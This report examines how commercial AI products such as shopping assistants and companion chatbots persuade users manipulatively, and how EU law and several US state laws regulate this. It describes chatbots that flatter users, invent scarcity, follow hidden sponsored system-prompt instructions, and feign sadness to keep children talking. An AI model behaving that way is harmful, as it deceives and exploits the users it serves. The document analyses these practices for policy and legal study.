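# Regulating Manipulative Persuasion by Commercial AI Products

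## What manipulation by a commercial AI product is

Many companies sell or give away conversational AI products, including general chatbots, shopping assistants and companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. People ask them what to buy, what to believe and what to do about money or health. The company behind the product often has an interest in the answer, because it earns more if the user picks a certain item, talks for longer or comes back. A product persuades manipulatively when it serves that interest by bypassing the user's judgement. Proposals for dealing with this include a general ban, special rules for minors, general duties that courts enforce, and keeping government out of AI speech altogether. Much of the disagreement starts with the word "manipulation", which philosophers still define in several incompatible ways.

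### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion uses facts and reasons that the person can examine and reject. For example, if a bookseller says that a novel is set in Lisbon, the customer can open the book and check.

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's ability to reason about a choice. The definition includes "impairing" because "bypassing", read literally, covers little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising, as the philosopher Robert Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). It would exclude guilt trips, which leave a person still reasoning, but less well. A definition that covered every non-rational influence would be too broad, since it would count wearing a good suit to a job interview as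 manipulation.

Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) describes a seller of a "natural pain medication" who truthfully cites dozens of satisfied customers, though no evidence exists that the product helps anyone. Consumer law's test for deception is whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the choice. Coercion involves force or the threat of it, and it usually happens in the open, since a robber needs the victim to understand the threat.

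Whether nudging counts as manipulation is contested. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that someone builds into a decision to help people choose better. For example, a cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level, or a surgeon might say that 90% of patients survive an operation without adding that 10% die. Defenders of nudges often argue that some arrangement is unavoidable, since something has to sit at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry responds that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the closing door. Similarly, a shopping assistant has to name some product first, but that does not entitle the shop to choose the order by any method it likes.

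### Whether manipulation must be hidden or intended

The best-known account of online manipulation, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they are not conscious of and "couldn't easily become aware of". This definition fits misdirection and gaslighting well, as well as a chatbot with a sales target the user doesn't know about.

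The hidden-influence view of manipulation fits guilt trips and nagging badly, because the target usually knows what is going on. Sunstein gives the example of someone who says they will be devastated if a friend misses their birthday party, which he counts as possible manipulation even if no trickery is involved. A companion chatbot that answers "goodnight" with a plea to stay is doing something similar, and just as openly. A defender of the hidden-influence view can reply that a user who sees the plea for what it is and stays anyway has acted on a bad reason, but is still responsible for the decision. That reply is consistent, but it means that open emotional pressure doesn't count as manipulation, even though such pressure is a large part of the worry about companion products.

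Sunstein doubts that any single definition is adequate and considers eight. The simplest describes manipulation as trickery that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He then replaces "trickery" with "influence" to include the use of guilt and deliberate complexity, such as terms so tangled that customers give up trying to understand them. The version he thinks may serve law and policy best also requires that the influence aim to affect thought or action and involve no lies or deception. He concedes that this is still a little too broad, since merely condescending to people also fails to respect their capacity to choose.

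Noggle's own theory, the Mistake Account of 2025, defines manipulation by what goes wrong in the target rather than by secrecy. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure gets the target to act against their better judgement. Sunstein objects that manipulators sometimes prevent mistakes, as when someone manipulates a friend out of smoking. Other philosophers have given up on strict definitions. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, with no sharp boundary.

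The disagreement over intent matters even more for software. Susser and colleagues require that someone impose the hidden influence on purpose. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator aim to get their way and be reckless about how they do it. Michael Klenk requires even less. He defines manipulation as negligent influence by someone who disregards whether their method shows the target any reason to go along.

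The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a kind of system that tries out different content, notifications and screen layouts and keeps whatever raises purchases or time on the platform. Such a system may well settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulative in a human salesman, even though no employee chose them. Under a strict intent requirement, it would not count as manipulative. Some philosophers accept that result, or say that the system exerts only "manipulation-like" influence. Others blame a designer who took too little care. The last position looks the most useful for commercial AI, because companies choose what their systems optimise even when they don't choose the tactics.

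### Process harm and outcome harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Google DeepMind researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the wrong done by using a manipulative method, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the loss a person suffers because the manipulation changed what they believed or did.

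Sunstein gives an example of each. In a hypothetical case, a dealer manipulates a customer into buying a car that the customer ends up enjoying a great deal. The customer has lost nothing, so if anything was wrong, it was the method. In a real case, after a new Federal Reserve regulation, American banks coaxed customers into opting in to costly overdraft programmes with lines such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". The wording played on loss aversion, people's tendency to dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, and Sunstein judges that it left customers worse off.

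Scholars have not settled which harm matters more. Susser and colleagues consider the challenge to a person's autonomy a deeper injury than economic loss. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, considers manipulation wrong both because it insults people's dignity and agency and because it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are affected. In *Preventing Theft* (2025), the epilogue to the same book, he writes about the time and money people lose on goods they wish did not exist.

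Some philosophers doubt that process harm is a serious harm. Sarah Buss argues that a manipulated person still makes a choice, and that manipulation is pervasive in human life and often benign, with courtship as her main example. Cohen thinks manipulation is not typically bad, because so much of it smooths over social awkwardness. These arguments are stronger for friends and lovers than for firms. Patricia Greenspan holds that the wrong of manipulation depends on the terms of the relationship, and a customer who asks an assistant for advice has reason to expect advice.

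A law against process harm can prohibit a method whether or not it causes a loss, while a law against outcome harm applies only when a loss has occurred or is predicted. The European Union's AI Act takes the second approach by tying its prohibition to significant harm.

### How sellers gain, and how the influence gets in

A company that runs an AI assistant gains most directly from sponsored recommendations. A publisher or hotel chain pays the company, and the assistant brings up its products. The simplest way to arrange this is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation starts and that users normally never see. Steering means directing a model's answers toward an aim the user did not set, and a single sentence in the prompt can do it.

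That sentence need not mention manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal in two experimental set-ups. In one, they also gave it specific manipulative cues to use. In the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The second set-up is closer to what a respectable company would plausibly write, but it may not be enough to prevent manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models instructed only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority.

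Companies also gain from engagement, the time and attention users give a product. Longer conversations leave more room for advertising, yield more data about users and strengthen the habit that keeps them subscribed. Manipulation for engagement usually works through interface design, such as default settings, notifications and the screen that appears when someone tries to cancel. A design that pushes users into choices they would not otherwise make is called a dark pattern. The technique predates today's chatbots. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described manipulation as the business model of much of the gambling and gaming industries and saw it spreading to low-cost airlines. Sunstein adds the social media feed that by default shows each person whatever holds their attention longest, such as conspiracy theories or make-up videos, when many would on reflection choose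 something else. A chatbot can also manipulate users through what it says. Smith and colleagues list guilt, fear of missing out and appeals for sympathy among the emotional tactics that researchers have found in AI systems.

The remaining gain is the least deliberate. Customers tend to return to a product that agrees with them, and models easily acquire sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This happens because developers ask people which of several answers they prefer, then train the model to give more answers of that kind. People often like hearing that they are right, so this training encourages agreement as well as helpfulness. Smith and colleagues warn that sycophancy can reinforce users' existing views and deepen their dependence on AI advice.

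Motive and route are only loosely linked. Training can reward long conversations, and a system prompt can include an instruction to flatter users. But the route affects how easily anyone can find the influence. An investigator could read a sales instruction in a system prompt, whereas a habit from training is spread through the model, with no written instruction to find.

### Four answers from a shopping assistant

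Suppose an online bookshop runs a chat assistant. A customer writes that she has never read anything about ancient Rome and wants one book to start with. A publisher has paid the shop to promote its new Roman history, a fine book that assumes a reading knowledge of Latin. The assistant might answer in any of these ways:

- (a) It recommends another publisher's short introduction, on the ground that the book assumes no background.
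- (b) It makes the same recommendation and shows the promoted history underneath, with the label "sponsored".
- (c) It recommends the promoted history, with no label, and says that the author is a leading scholar, that the book won a prize and that reviewers loved it. All of this is true. It leaves out the Latin.
- (d) It recommends the promoted history and adds that only two copies remain. The warehouse holds four hundred.

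The recommendation on merit is rational persuasion on any of these accounts. The answer with the labelled title very likely is too, because the customer knows why the second book is there and still has an honest recommendation to compare it with.

Invented scarcity is mostly an easy case to classify as manipulation. Susser and colleagues would count it because the customer cannot check the stock. Noggle would too, because it gives her a false belief and makes her hurry more than the facts warrant. Akbulut and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation. Sunstein's preferred wording for law, however, excludes lies and so leaves out invented scarcity. He does not mean to excuse the shop, but puts its conduct in a different category. A statute that used his definition would need a separate rule against deception.

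The authors disagree about the true but selected facts. On the hidden-influence view, the answer is manipulative because a payment the customer cannot see determined which facts she heard, so a "sponsored" label would remove much of the objection. On Noggle's view, a label might change nothing. If she ends up thinking about the prize when she should be asking whether she can read the book, she is focusing on the wrong thing, and that is a mistake whether or not she knows who paid. Sunstein calls the seller in a similar example, about pain medication, deceptive. By the same reasoning, the bookshop deceives her if it intends her to conclude that the book suits a beginner. If the praise only distracts her from asking whether she can read it, "manipulation" is the better word.

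Every recommendation selects facts, even one made on merit, as an advertiser will point out. A paid recommendation differs in what drives the selection. If the publisher stopped paying, the selective praise would disappear, even though the customer's needs had not changed. The philosopher Moti Gorin describes this kind of influence as one that "deliberately fails to track reasons".

The word "deliberately" is a problem here. Suppose the shop took no payment and wrote no instruction, but trained the assistant on completed sales, and the assistant came to praise expensive books selectively because selective praise sold them. The customer reads the same sentences. Under the intent requirement of Susser and colleagues, she is no longer the target of manipulation, but under Klenk's negligence standard she is. Noggle's test gives the same result as before, as long as the answer works by inducing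 her mistake.

### The policy question

Lawmakers must first decide whether to restrict any of these practices. Few people would defend the invented scarcity or forbid the labelled title, so the hard choices concern selective praise, flattery and emotional pressure. A government that polices what chatbots tell people also gains some power over speech. State-created danger, meaning harm from the government's own acts, such as propaganda, censorship or dictated AI outputs, could be worse than anything a bookshop does to its customers. Someone who thinks private manipulation is the greater threat must still ask whether regulators would reduce it, or would miss the clever cases, burden honest sellers and add pressures of their own.

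## The case for a general ban on manipulative techniques

A general ban would forbid companies from using manipulative techniques on any user, adult or child. The European Union has come closest to enacting one. Article 5 of its 2024 AI Act already prohibits some manipulation by AI systems. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a broader prohibition in a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act.

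### Why supporters want a ban

The argument begins with a customer's right to decide how to spend her own money and time. A bookseller who panics her into buying, instead of giving her reasons, has in effect made that decision for her, even though she pressed the button. Sunstein concludes that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, by governments as well as companies. He thinks welfarists can accept this right as readily as Kantians, because a manipulator usually knows less than the customer about what is good for her.

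Sunstein compares manipulation to theft. The law forbids taking people's money by force or by lies, and he thinks it should also forbid taking it by manipulation, at least in the clearest cases. But he is wary of a general legal right not to be manipulated, which would be vague and would probably cover too much. The law doesn't forbid all lies, only particular kinds, such as fraud. He would likewise start by prohibiting particular manipulative practices, so his argument supports a list of forbidden tactics better than it supports a general ban.

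Supporters also doubt that people can protect themselves. A company can test which wording sells across millions of conversations, while a customer sees only her own. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) traces manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement, and to imbalances of power and information in digital markets. If a customer doesn't know that an assistant has a sales target, she has no reason to complain, sue or switch to a competitor.

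A general ban would also be consistent with existing EU law, which already bars subliminal techniques from television advertising. Since 2005 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against unfair selling, has prohibited misleading and aggressive practices. Its blacklist of tactics that are always unlawful includes falsely claiming that a product will be available only for a very limited time. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* lists further restrictions on dark patterns in the EU's laws on large platforms and on data. Most of these rules were written for cruder media than chatbots. A countdown clock on a website looks the same to every visitor, whereas an assistant can learn that a customer needs a birthday present by tomorrow and press her on that. A legislature that forbids false countdown clocks has little reason to let an assistant manipulate customers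 in conversation, even if the assistant turns out to be no more effective.

The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) bases its case on gaps in the law. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) names AI-enabled manipulation, dark patterns and addictive design among the new unfair practices. BEUC considers the AI Act limited in scope and wants lawmakers to rework general consumer law, which it sees as the safety net beneath the Act. In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), BEUC's director general, Agustín Reyna, calls for "clear redlines" where companies design websites to exploit people's vulnerabilities. BEUC also cites a study published by the Commission in 2022, in which 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers contained at least one dark pattern.

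The 97% figure is a problem for supporters of a ban because the 2005 directive was in force the whole time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, accepts that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design. She argues that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. With a blacklist, an authority need only prove that the company used the tactic.

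### What the AI Act prohibits

Points (a) and (b) of Article 5(1) have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the article. Under point (a), a practice is unlawful only if it meets several conditions at once.

The prohibition applies only if the system uses a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work below awareness, for example through images that flash by too fast to notice. The Commission describes manipulative techniques as those that aim to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, such as messages tailored to someone's personal data and weak points. In the Commission's view, a system that picks up manipulative techniques in training can still fall under the prohibition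 even if nobody intended it, so the word "purposefully" does not necessarily excuse an assistant that learned selective praise from sales data.

The technique must also have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. Because the effect is enough, an authority can rely on what the system did to people, even without documents showing that the company meant to distort their behaviour. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede its articles, the company need not have intended any harm.

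Material distortion means that the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This wording closely follows the 2005 directive, so authorities can use two decades of consumer cases to interpret it.

Finally, the distorted decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission judges its significance by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and by how vulnerable the victims are. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel stressed and unwell while they quit, but the Commission does not count this as significant harm, so the chatbot falls outside the prohibition. This result should trouble anyone who cares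 about process harm, because subliminal influence bypasses judgement about as completely as any technique can.

The technique has to cause the impaired decision, and that decision has to cause the harm. If a customer would have bought the same thing anyway, this requirement is not met, however badly the assistant behaved.

Point (b) prohibits AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, whatever technique they use. Like point (a), it requires material distortion and significant harm. One example in the guidelines is a system that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory financial products. The Commission does not include loneliness among these vulnerabilities, because anyone can be lonely, though it accepts that exploiting loneliness could violate point (a). An authority that accuses a companion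 chatbot of exploiting lonely adults would therefore have to prove that the chatbot used a technique forbidden by point (a).

The Commission says personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself. A system may pick advertisements to suit a user's preferences as long as it avoids the forbidden techniques and does not exploit the vulnerabilities in point (b). The recitals also protect common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws. An assistant may therefore remember that a customer likes Roman history and recommend books about it.

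The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have imposed a fine under point (a) or (b) or published a decision applying either. The provisions on fines took effect only in August 2025, so the absence of cases is weak evidence of how companies behave, but it does mean that nobody has tested the conditions against a real product.

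### The bookshop under the AI Act

The bookshop assistant described earlier can recommend a short introduction on its merits to the beginner without using any forbidden technique. It can also include the promoted history, which assumes knowledge of Latin, with a "sponsored" label.

Invented scarcity involves a forbidden technique, because the assistant lies about the stock. If the customer would otherwise have looked inside and noticed the Latin, the lie has also materially distorted her decision. Selective praise probably meets the same conditions, at least if the shop meant her to conclude that the book suits a beginner. In both cases, though, she loses perhaps €30 and an evening spent on the book. That is hard to call significant harm, so Article 5 does not prohibit either answer.

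Suppose the shop plays the same trick on 200,000 customers, who lose €6 million between them. Point (a) covers harm to a group of persons, and the Commission counts scale as a factor, so an authority could argue that the small losses together amount to significant harm. A court could instead hold that a group suffers significant harm only if its members do.

A different product would change the result. If an assistant falsely tells someone deep in debt that a high-interest loan is available only until midnight, she could lose her home. If the assistant targeted her because of her debts, point (b) might also apply. The false urgency is the same in both cases, so whether Article 5 forbids it depends largely on what the company is selling.

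The bookshop is still breaking the law, because the 2005 directive sets a much lower threshold. A misleading practice is unlawful if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The lie about stock meets that test, and the hidden payment very likely does. The gap in the AI Act therefore matters less for plain commercial lies than for conduct that consumer law also handles badly, chiefly emotional influence over a long period.

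### Slow harm from long conversations

In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) imagines a companion chatbot that brings up a child's loneliness from the day before, claims to have missed the child and promises constant company. No single message looks harmful, but over weeks or months the child may come to rely more on the chatbot and less on other people. Roeingh observes that the AI Act's drafters did not have such relationships in mind when they wrote Article 5.

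The recitals mention harms that accumulate over time, and the Commission considers cumulative effects when it judges significance. Proving such harm is the greater difficulty. If a man talks to a companion chatbot every night for eight months and lets his friendships lapse, an authority would have to find a forbidden technique among thousands of friendly messages. It would then have to identify a decision he would not otherwise have made, though his largest decision may have been to stay another ten minutes. It would also have to show that the chatbot caused the loss of his friendships, though they may already have been fading, and that may be why he downloaded the app. The company holds most of the records that could settle these questions.

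Deleting the word "significant" from Article 5 would make such cases somewhat easier to bring. The usual objection is that this would also catch ordinary selling. Shop assistants tell customers that a jacket looks wonderful on them, and bakeries let the smell of bread drift into the street. These tactics work partly by bypassing customers' reasoning, and they often cost customers a little money. If any loss were enough, a chatbot that praised the jacket could expose its operator to a fine of 7% of turnover. Cautious companies might then make their assistants say less about products, including things customers want to know.

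That is a good reason not to delete one word and leave the rest of Article 5 as it is, but a weaker reason to keep a high harm threshold in every law. The 2005 directive has no such threshold, and staff in clothes shops can still compliment customers. It avoids banning ordinary selling by using a test of whether a practice is misleading or aggressive. A legislature could likewise lower the harm threshold if it defined the forbidden techniques narrowly enough, though that assumes manipulation and persuasion can be distinguished by a rule.

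Invented scarcity is easy to define, but emotional dependence is much harder to define because, as Roeingh points out, emotional engagement may be what makes an AI companion useful to a lonely teenager. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act of September 2026 would address features "likely to create emotional dependencies", but only in products that minors can use.

### The Digital Fairness Act proposal

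The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), COM(2026) 1100, would add a ban on manipulation to general consumer law. It is a proposal and is not yet binding. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text, and neither has taken a position. The proposal would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that keeps its substance but applies directly throughout the EU, in place of 27 national versions. It would also add rules on dark patterns, addictive design, influencer marketing and other practices. The Commission argues that the directive predates the attention economy and personalisation.

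According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the general prohibition in Article 10 would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU's Digital Services Act has similar wording, but it covers only online platforms and exempts practices that consumer and data protection law already govern. Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, and its wording does not require significant harm.

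The article also refers to a blacklist of deceptive designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. Dolejš (2026), in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the proposal blacklists 62 practices, ten of them dark patterns. These include creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. Domínguez de Olazábal also mentions fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. A chatbot that answered every refusal with another plea would seem to fit the last of these.

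Article 10(3) would let the Commission add to or modify this list of designs by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers granted by the legislature. At present only the legislature can change the directive's blacklist, which is slow when companies can alter a chatbot's tactics in an afternoon. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the new power and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog raises a constitutional difficulty, since EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature and an outright prohibition may be one of them.

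The Commission could itself investigate companies for widespread infringements with an EU dimension and fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. In coordinated cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. Central enforcement is a large part of the reason for replacing the directive, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

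### How the proposal would reach chatbots

Article 10 concerns interfaces, and a chat window is plainly part of one. It is less clear whether "operating" an interface includes every sentence a model produces in it. Instructing the assistant in a system prompt to invent shortages looks like operating the interface deceptively. Flattery that the model learned in training is a harder case. If Article 10 does not cover the words themselves, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices still could, since the proposal carries them over from the directive and they apply to all commercial practices.

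Companion chatbots raise a further difficulty because users often buy nothing during the conversation. Consumer law protects "transactional decisions", and the proposal would specify that continuing to use a service is one. Sibony and colleagues present this as a clarification of how the directive has come to be interpreted. The new wording would make it easier to argue that a chatbot's pleas not to log off distort an economic decision, even when users pay nothing extra.

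Article 17 is even more relevant to companion products, but it would require less of companies. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it lists "certain AI interactions", along with autoplay and endless scrolling, among the features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Companies would mostly have to provide only an off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She objects that, among respondents to the public consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. Those respondents are not a representative sample of the public, since they chose to answer and already wanted action. Her more serious worry is that a company might use its off switch as a defence against the general ban on manipulation, and she wants the text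 to rule this out.

The proposal's most specific rules on AI concern software that can act for a consumer, for example by concluding a contract. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would cover a retailer's own shopping assistant as well as independent agents that buy from many shops. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every purchase, some or none. If the provider has a conflict of interest with the merchant, such as a payment for proposing a contract, the agent would have to disclose it and obtain confirmation whatever the consumer chose. An assistant that earns commissions would therefore have to ask before buying, even where one funded by subscriptions would not. Dolejš cites the law firm Bristows' view that the rules would apply even when the user approves each purchase.

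This proposal would be stricter on the bookshop than the AI Act. The blacklist appears to cover its invented scarcity, so the customer's small loss would be no defence. If the assistant can place orders, it would have to disclose the publisher's payment before she buys the Roman history. If it only recommends books, Article 26 probably would not apply, and the hidden payment would fall under the general rules on misleading omissions, much as it does now.

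The proposal may protect adults going through a difficult time less than campaigners want. It would widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people in a "specific misfortune or circumstance", but only one grave enough to impair their judgement. Sibony and colleagues see progress in recognising that personal circumstances, and not only age or disability, can make people vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal stresses that these circumstances can be as ordinary as exhaustion, money worries or loneliness. A companion chatbot could exploit a user during a lonely evening that no one could call grave.

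Industry's main objection is that the new law is unnecessary. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. Peters (2026), in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*, makes the same objection for a technology trade association, which would prefer stronger enforcement of existing rules. They are right about the invented scarcity, which is already unlawful. But much of the proposal would improve enforcement, through the blacklist, the Commission's own powers and the larger fines. The objection is also weaker against the rules on shopping agents and addictive features, which have no close equivalent in the directive. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses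 a year, including the value of people's time.

The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, so they cannot bind a chatbot company before 2028.

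## The case for restricting companion chatbots used by minors

American states already have binding rules on companion chatbots, and the strictest protect only users under 18. Someone who distrusts a general ban on manipulation can still support these rules for minors, because the usual arguments for leaving adults alone are weaker when applied to children.

### Why children are a separate case

Opponents of a general ban often say that adults can protect themselves by finding out what a product is, deciding whether they want it and leaving if it serves them badly. A 13-year-old who has confided in a chatbot every evening for months is much less able to do this. She may not realise that the company profits when the chatbot pleads with her to keep talking, and if she thinks of it as a friend, she may feel that leaving would be cruel. Most legal systems already give a child's consent little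 weight, for example by letting minors back out of many contracts and forbidding shops to sell them alcohol. Limiting what a company may do to her therefore takes away less of her freedom than the same limit would take from an adult.

Parents are supposed to make up for a child's inexperience, but they rarely see their children's conversations with chatbots. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) describes a letter to Governor Kathy Hochul from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. Hochul said he had told the chatbot what he intended but had never told his parents.

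*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo for the New York bill also describes chatbots that feign sadness when a young user loses interest, so that guilt keeps the child talking. Definitions that limit manipulation to hidden influence exclude such open pressure, but a child is harder to hold responsible than an adult for giving in to it.

The argument is much stronger for an eight-year-old than for someone who turns 18 next month. It is also hard to limit to minors, because lonely adults may have no better judgement when they are upset. Supporters of age limits can answer that the law has to set a cutoff somewhere and that 18 is the familiar one.

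### What New York's law covers

Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". As Brinsa notes, a product doesn't have to be marketed as a friend to be covered, so the law can reach general-purpose assistants. The duties fall on the operator, the business that provides the chatbot to the user.

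The law exempts businesses' internal tools. It also exempts chatbots used only for customer service or product information, and those used only for research, technical help or efficiency improvements, provided in both cases that they cannot respond on other topics. The bookshop assistant would therefore be exempt if it could discuss only the shop's books, even if it invented a shortage to hurry a 12-year-old. Ordinary consumer law would have to address that false claim. If the assistant could also chat about the child's bad day at school, the shop would lose the exemption.

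For users under 18, the law prohibits features that "at any point" in an interaction do any of the following:

1. suggest that the chatbot is a real or fictional person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions;
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
3. frame outputs as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals, even if the user asked for them;
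4. flatter the user or engage in sycophancy;
5. bring up the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response;
6. use information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session;
7. deceive minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature;
8. simulate companionship or deceive minors in some further way that the attorney general identifies by regulation;
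9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse;
10. encourage the user to keep the conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help from professionals or suitable adults;
11. optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails;
12. produce or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material.

Few people would defend promoting suicide or sending children sexual material. Most of the dispute is about the first six items, which cover much of what makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to. The first item seems to forbid a chatbot from answering questions as Julius Caesar, even when a student asks it to. If she asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, the ban on personal opinions seems to rule out "I prefer the second" but allow "the second states your argument sooner", which is more useful to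 her because she can check the reason. The ban may therefore sometimes push chatbots towards rational persuasion, though it would probably also make them less warm.

None of these items requires proof that the child suffered a loss or that the company meant to manipulate anyone. New York has mostly legislated against process harm, unlike the EU in Article 5 of its AI Act.

### How the law establishes age and punishes violations

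The law defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be under 18. However, an operator may provide the prohibited features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor, so it cannot escape the restrictions by avoiding learning users' ages. In practice, it must either check ages or give everyone the restricted version.

Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, the operator must check users' ages by a reasonable method that guards against circumvention and retains little data. A user's statement about age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator. The operator may use the data only to determine age and must delete it immediately afterwards, unless another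 law requires otherwise.

Only the attorney general can sue under the law. The remedies include injunctions, damages, repayment of profits and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not define a single violation. If each flattering message counted as one, a company would face penalties of up to $25 million for a thousand messages.

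The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), went further in some respects. It let injured people sue for punitive damages, and it presumed that a chatbot that had encouraged a user's self-harm had contributed to it, unless the defendant proved otherwise. It also forbade chatbots to call themselves "I" or "me". Legislators removed all of this, but the final law prohibits flattery outright, whereas the original bill prohibited it only when the chatbot prioritised it over the user's safety.

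### Washington, California and the other states

Washington's HB 2225, which takes effect in 2027, also restricts emotional pressure on minors but describes it more narrowly. It targets "manipulative engagement techniques", such as simulating distress when a user wants to end a conversation. This wording is closer than New York's list to what most people mean by manipulation. A chatbot could probably remember a child's allergy without violating the Washington law. Washington also lets injured users sue, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the attorney general's priorities and budget.

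California began with SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *California Enacts Landmark Age Verification, Social Media Warning, and AI Chatbot Safety*). It mainly requires disclosures and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

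The state's second law, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, goes much further. Operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Each operator also has to examine how its chatbot could harm children and document what it did to remove those dangers, and an independent auditor checks its compliance (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). The September package of laws also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). Newsom signed related measures too, including standards for independent AI auditors and a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16 (DanvilleSanRamon).

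| Law | Products covered | Main restrictions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Most conversational AI, except narrow business and research tools | Twelve features for under-18s, including simulated emotion and flattery | Attorney general |
| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbots | Manipulative engagement techniques with minors; posing as human to anyone | Attorney general and injured users |
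| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Operating without a suicide protocol; sexually explicit images for known minors | Injured users |
| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots | Emotionally manipulative behaviour towards minors | Independent audits check compliance |

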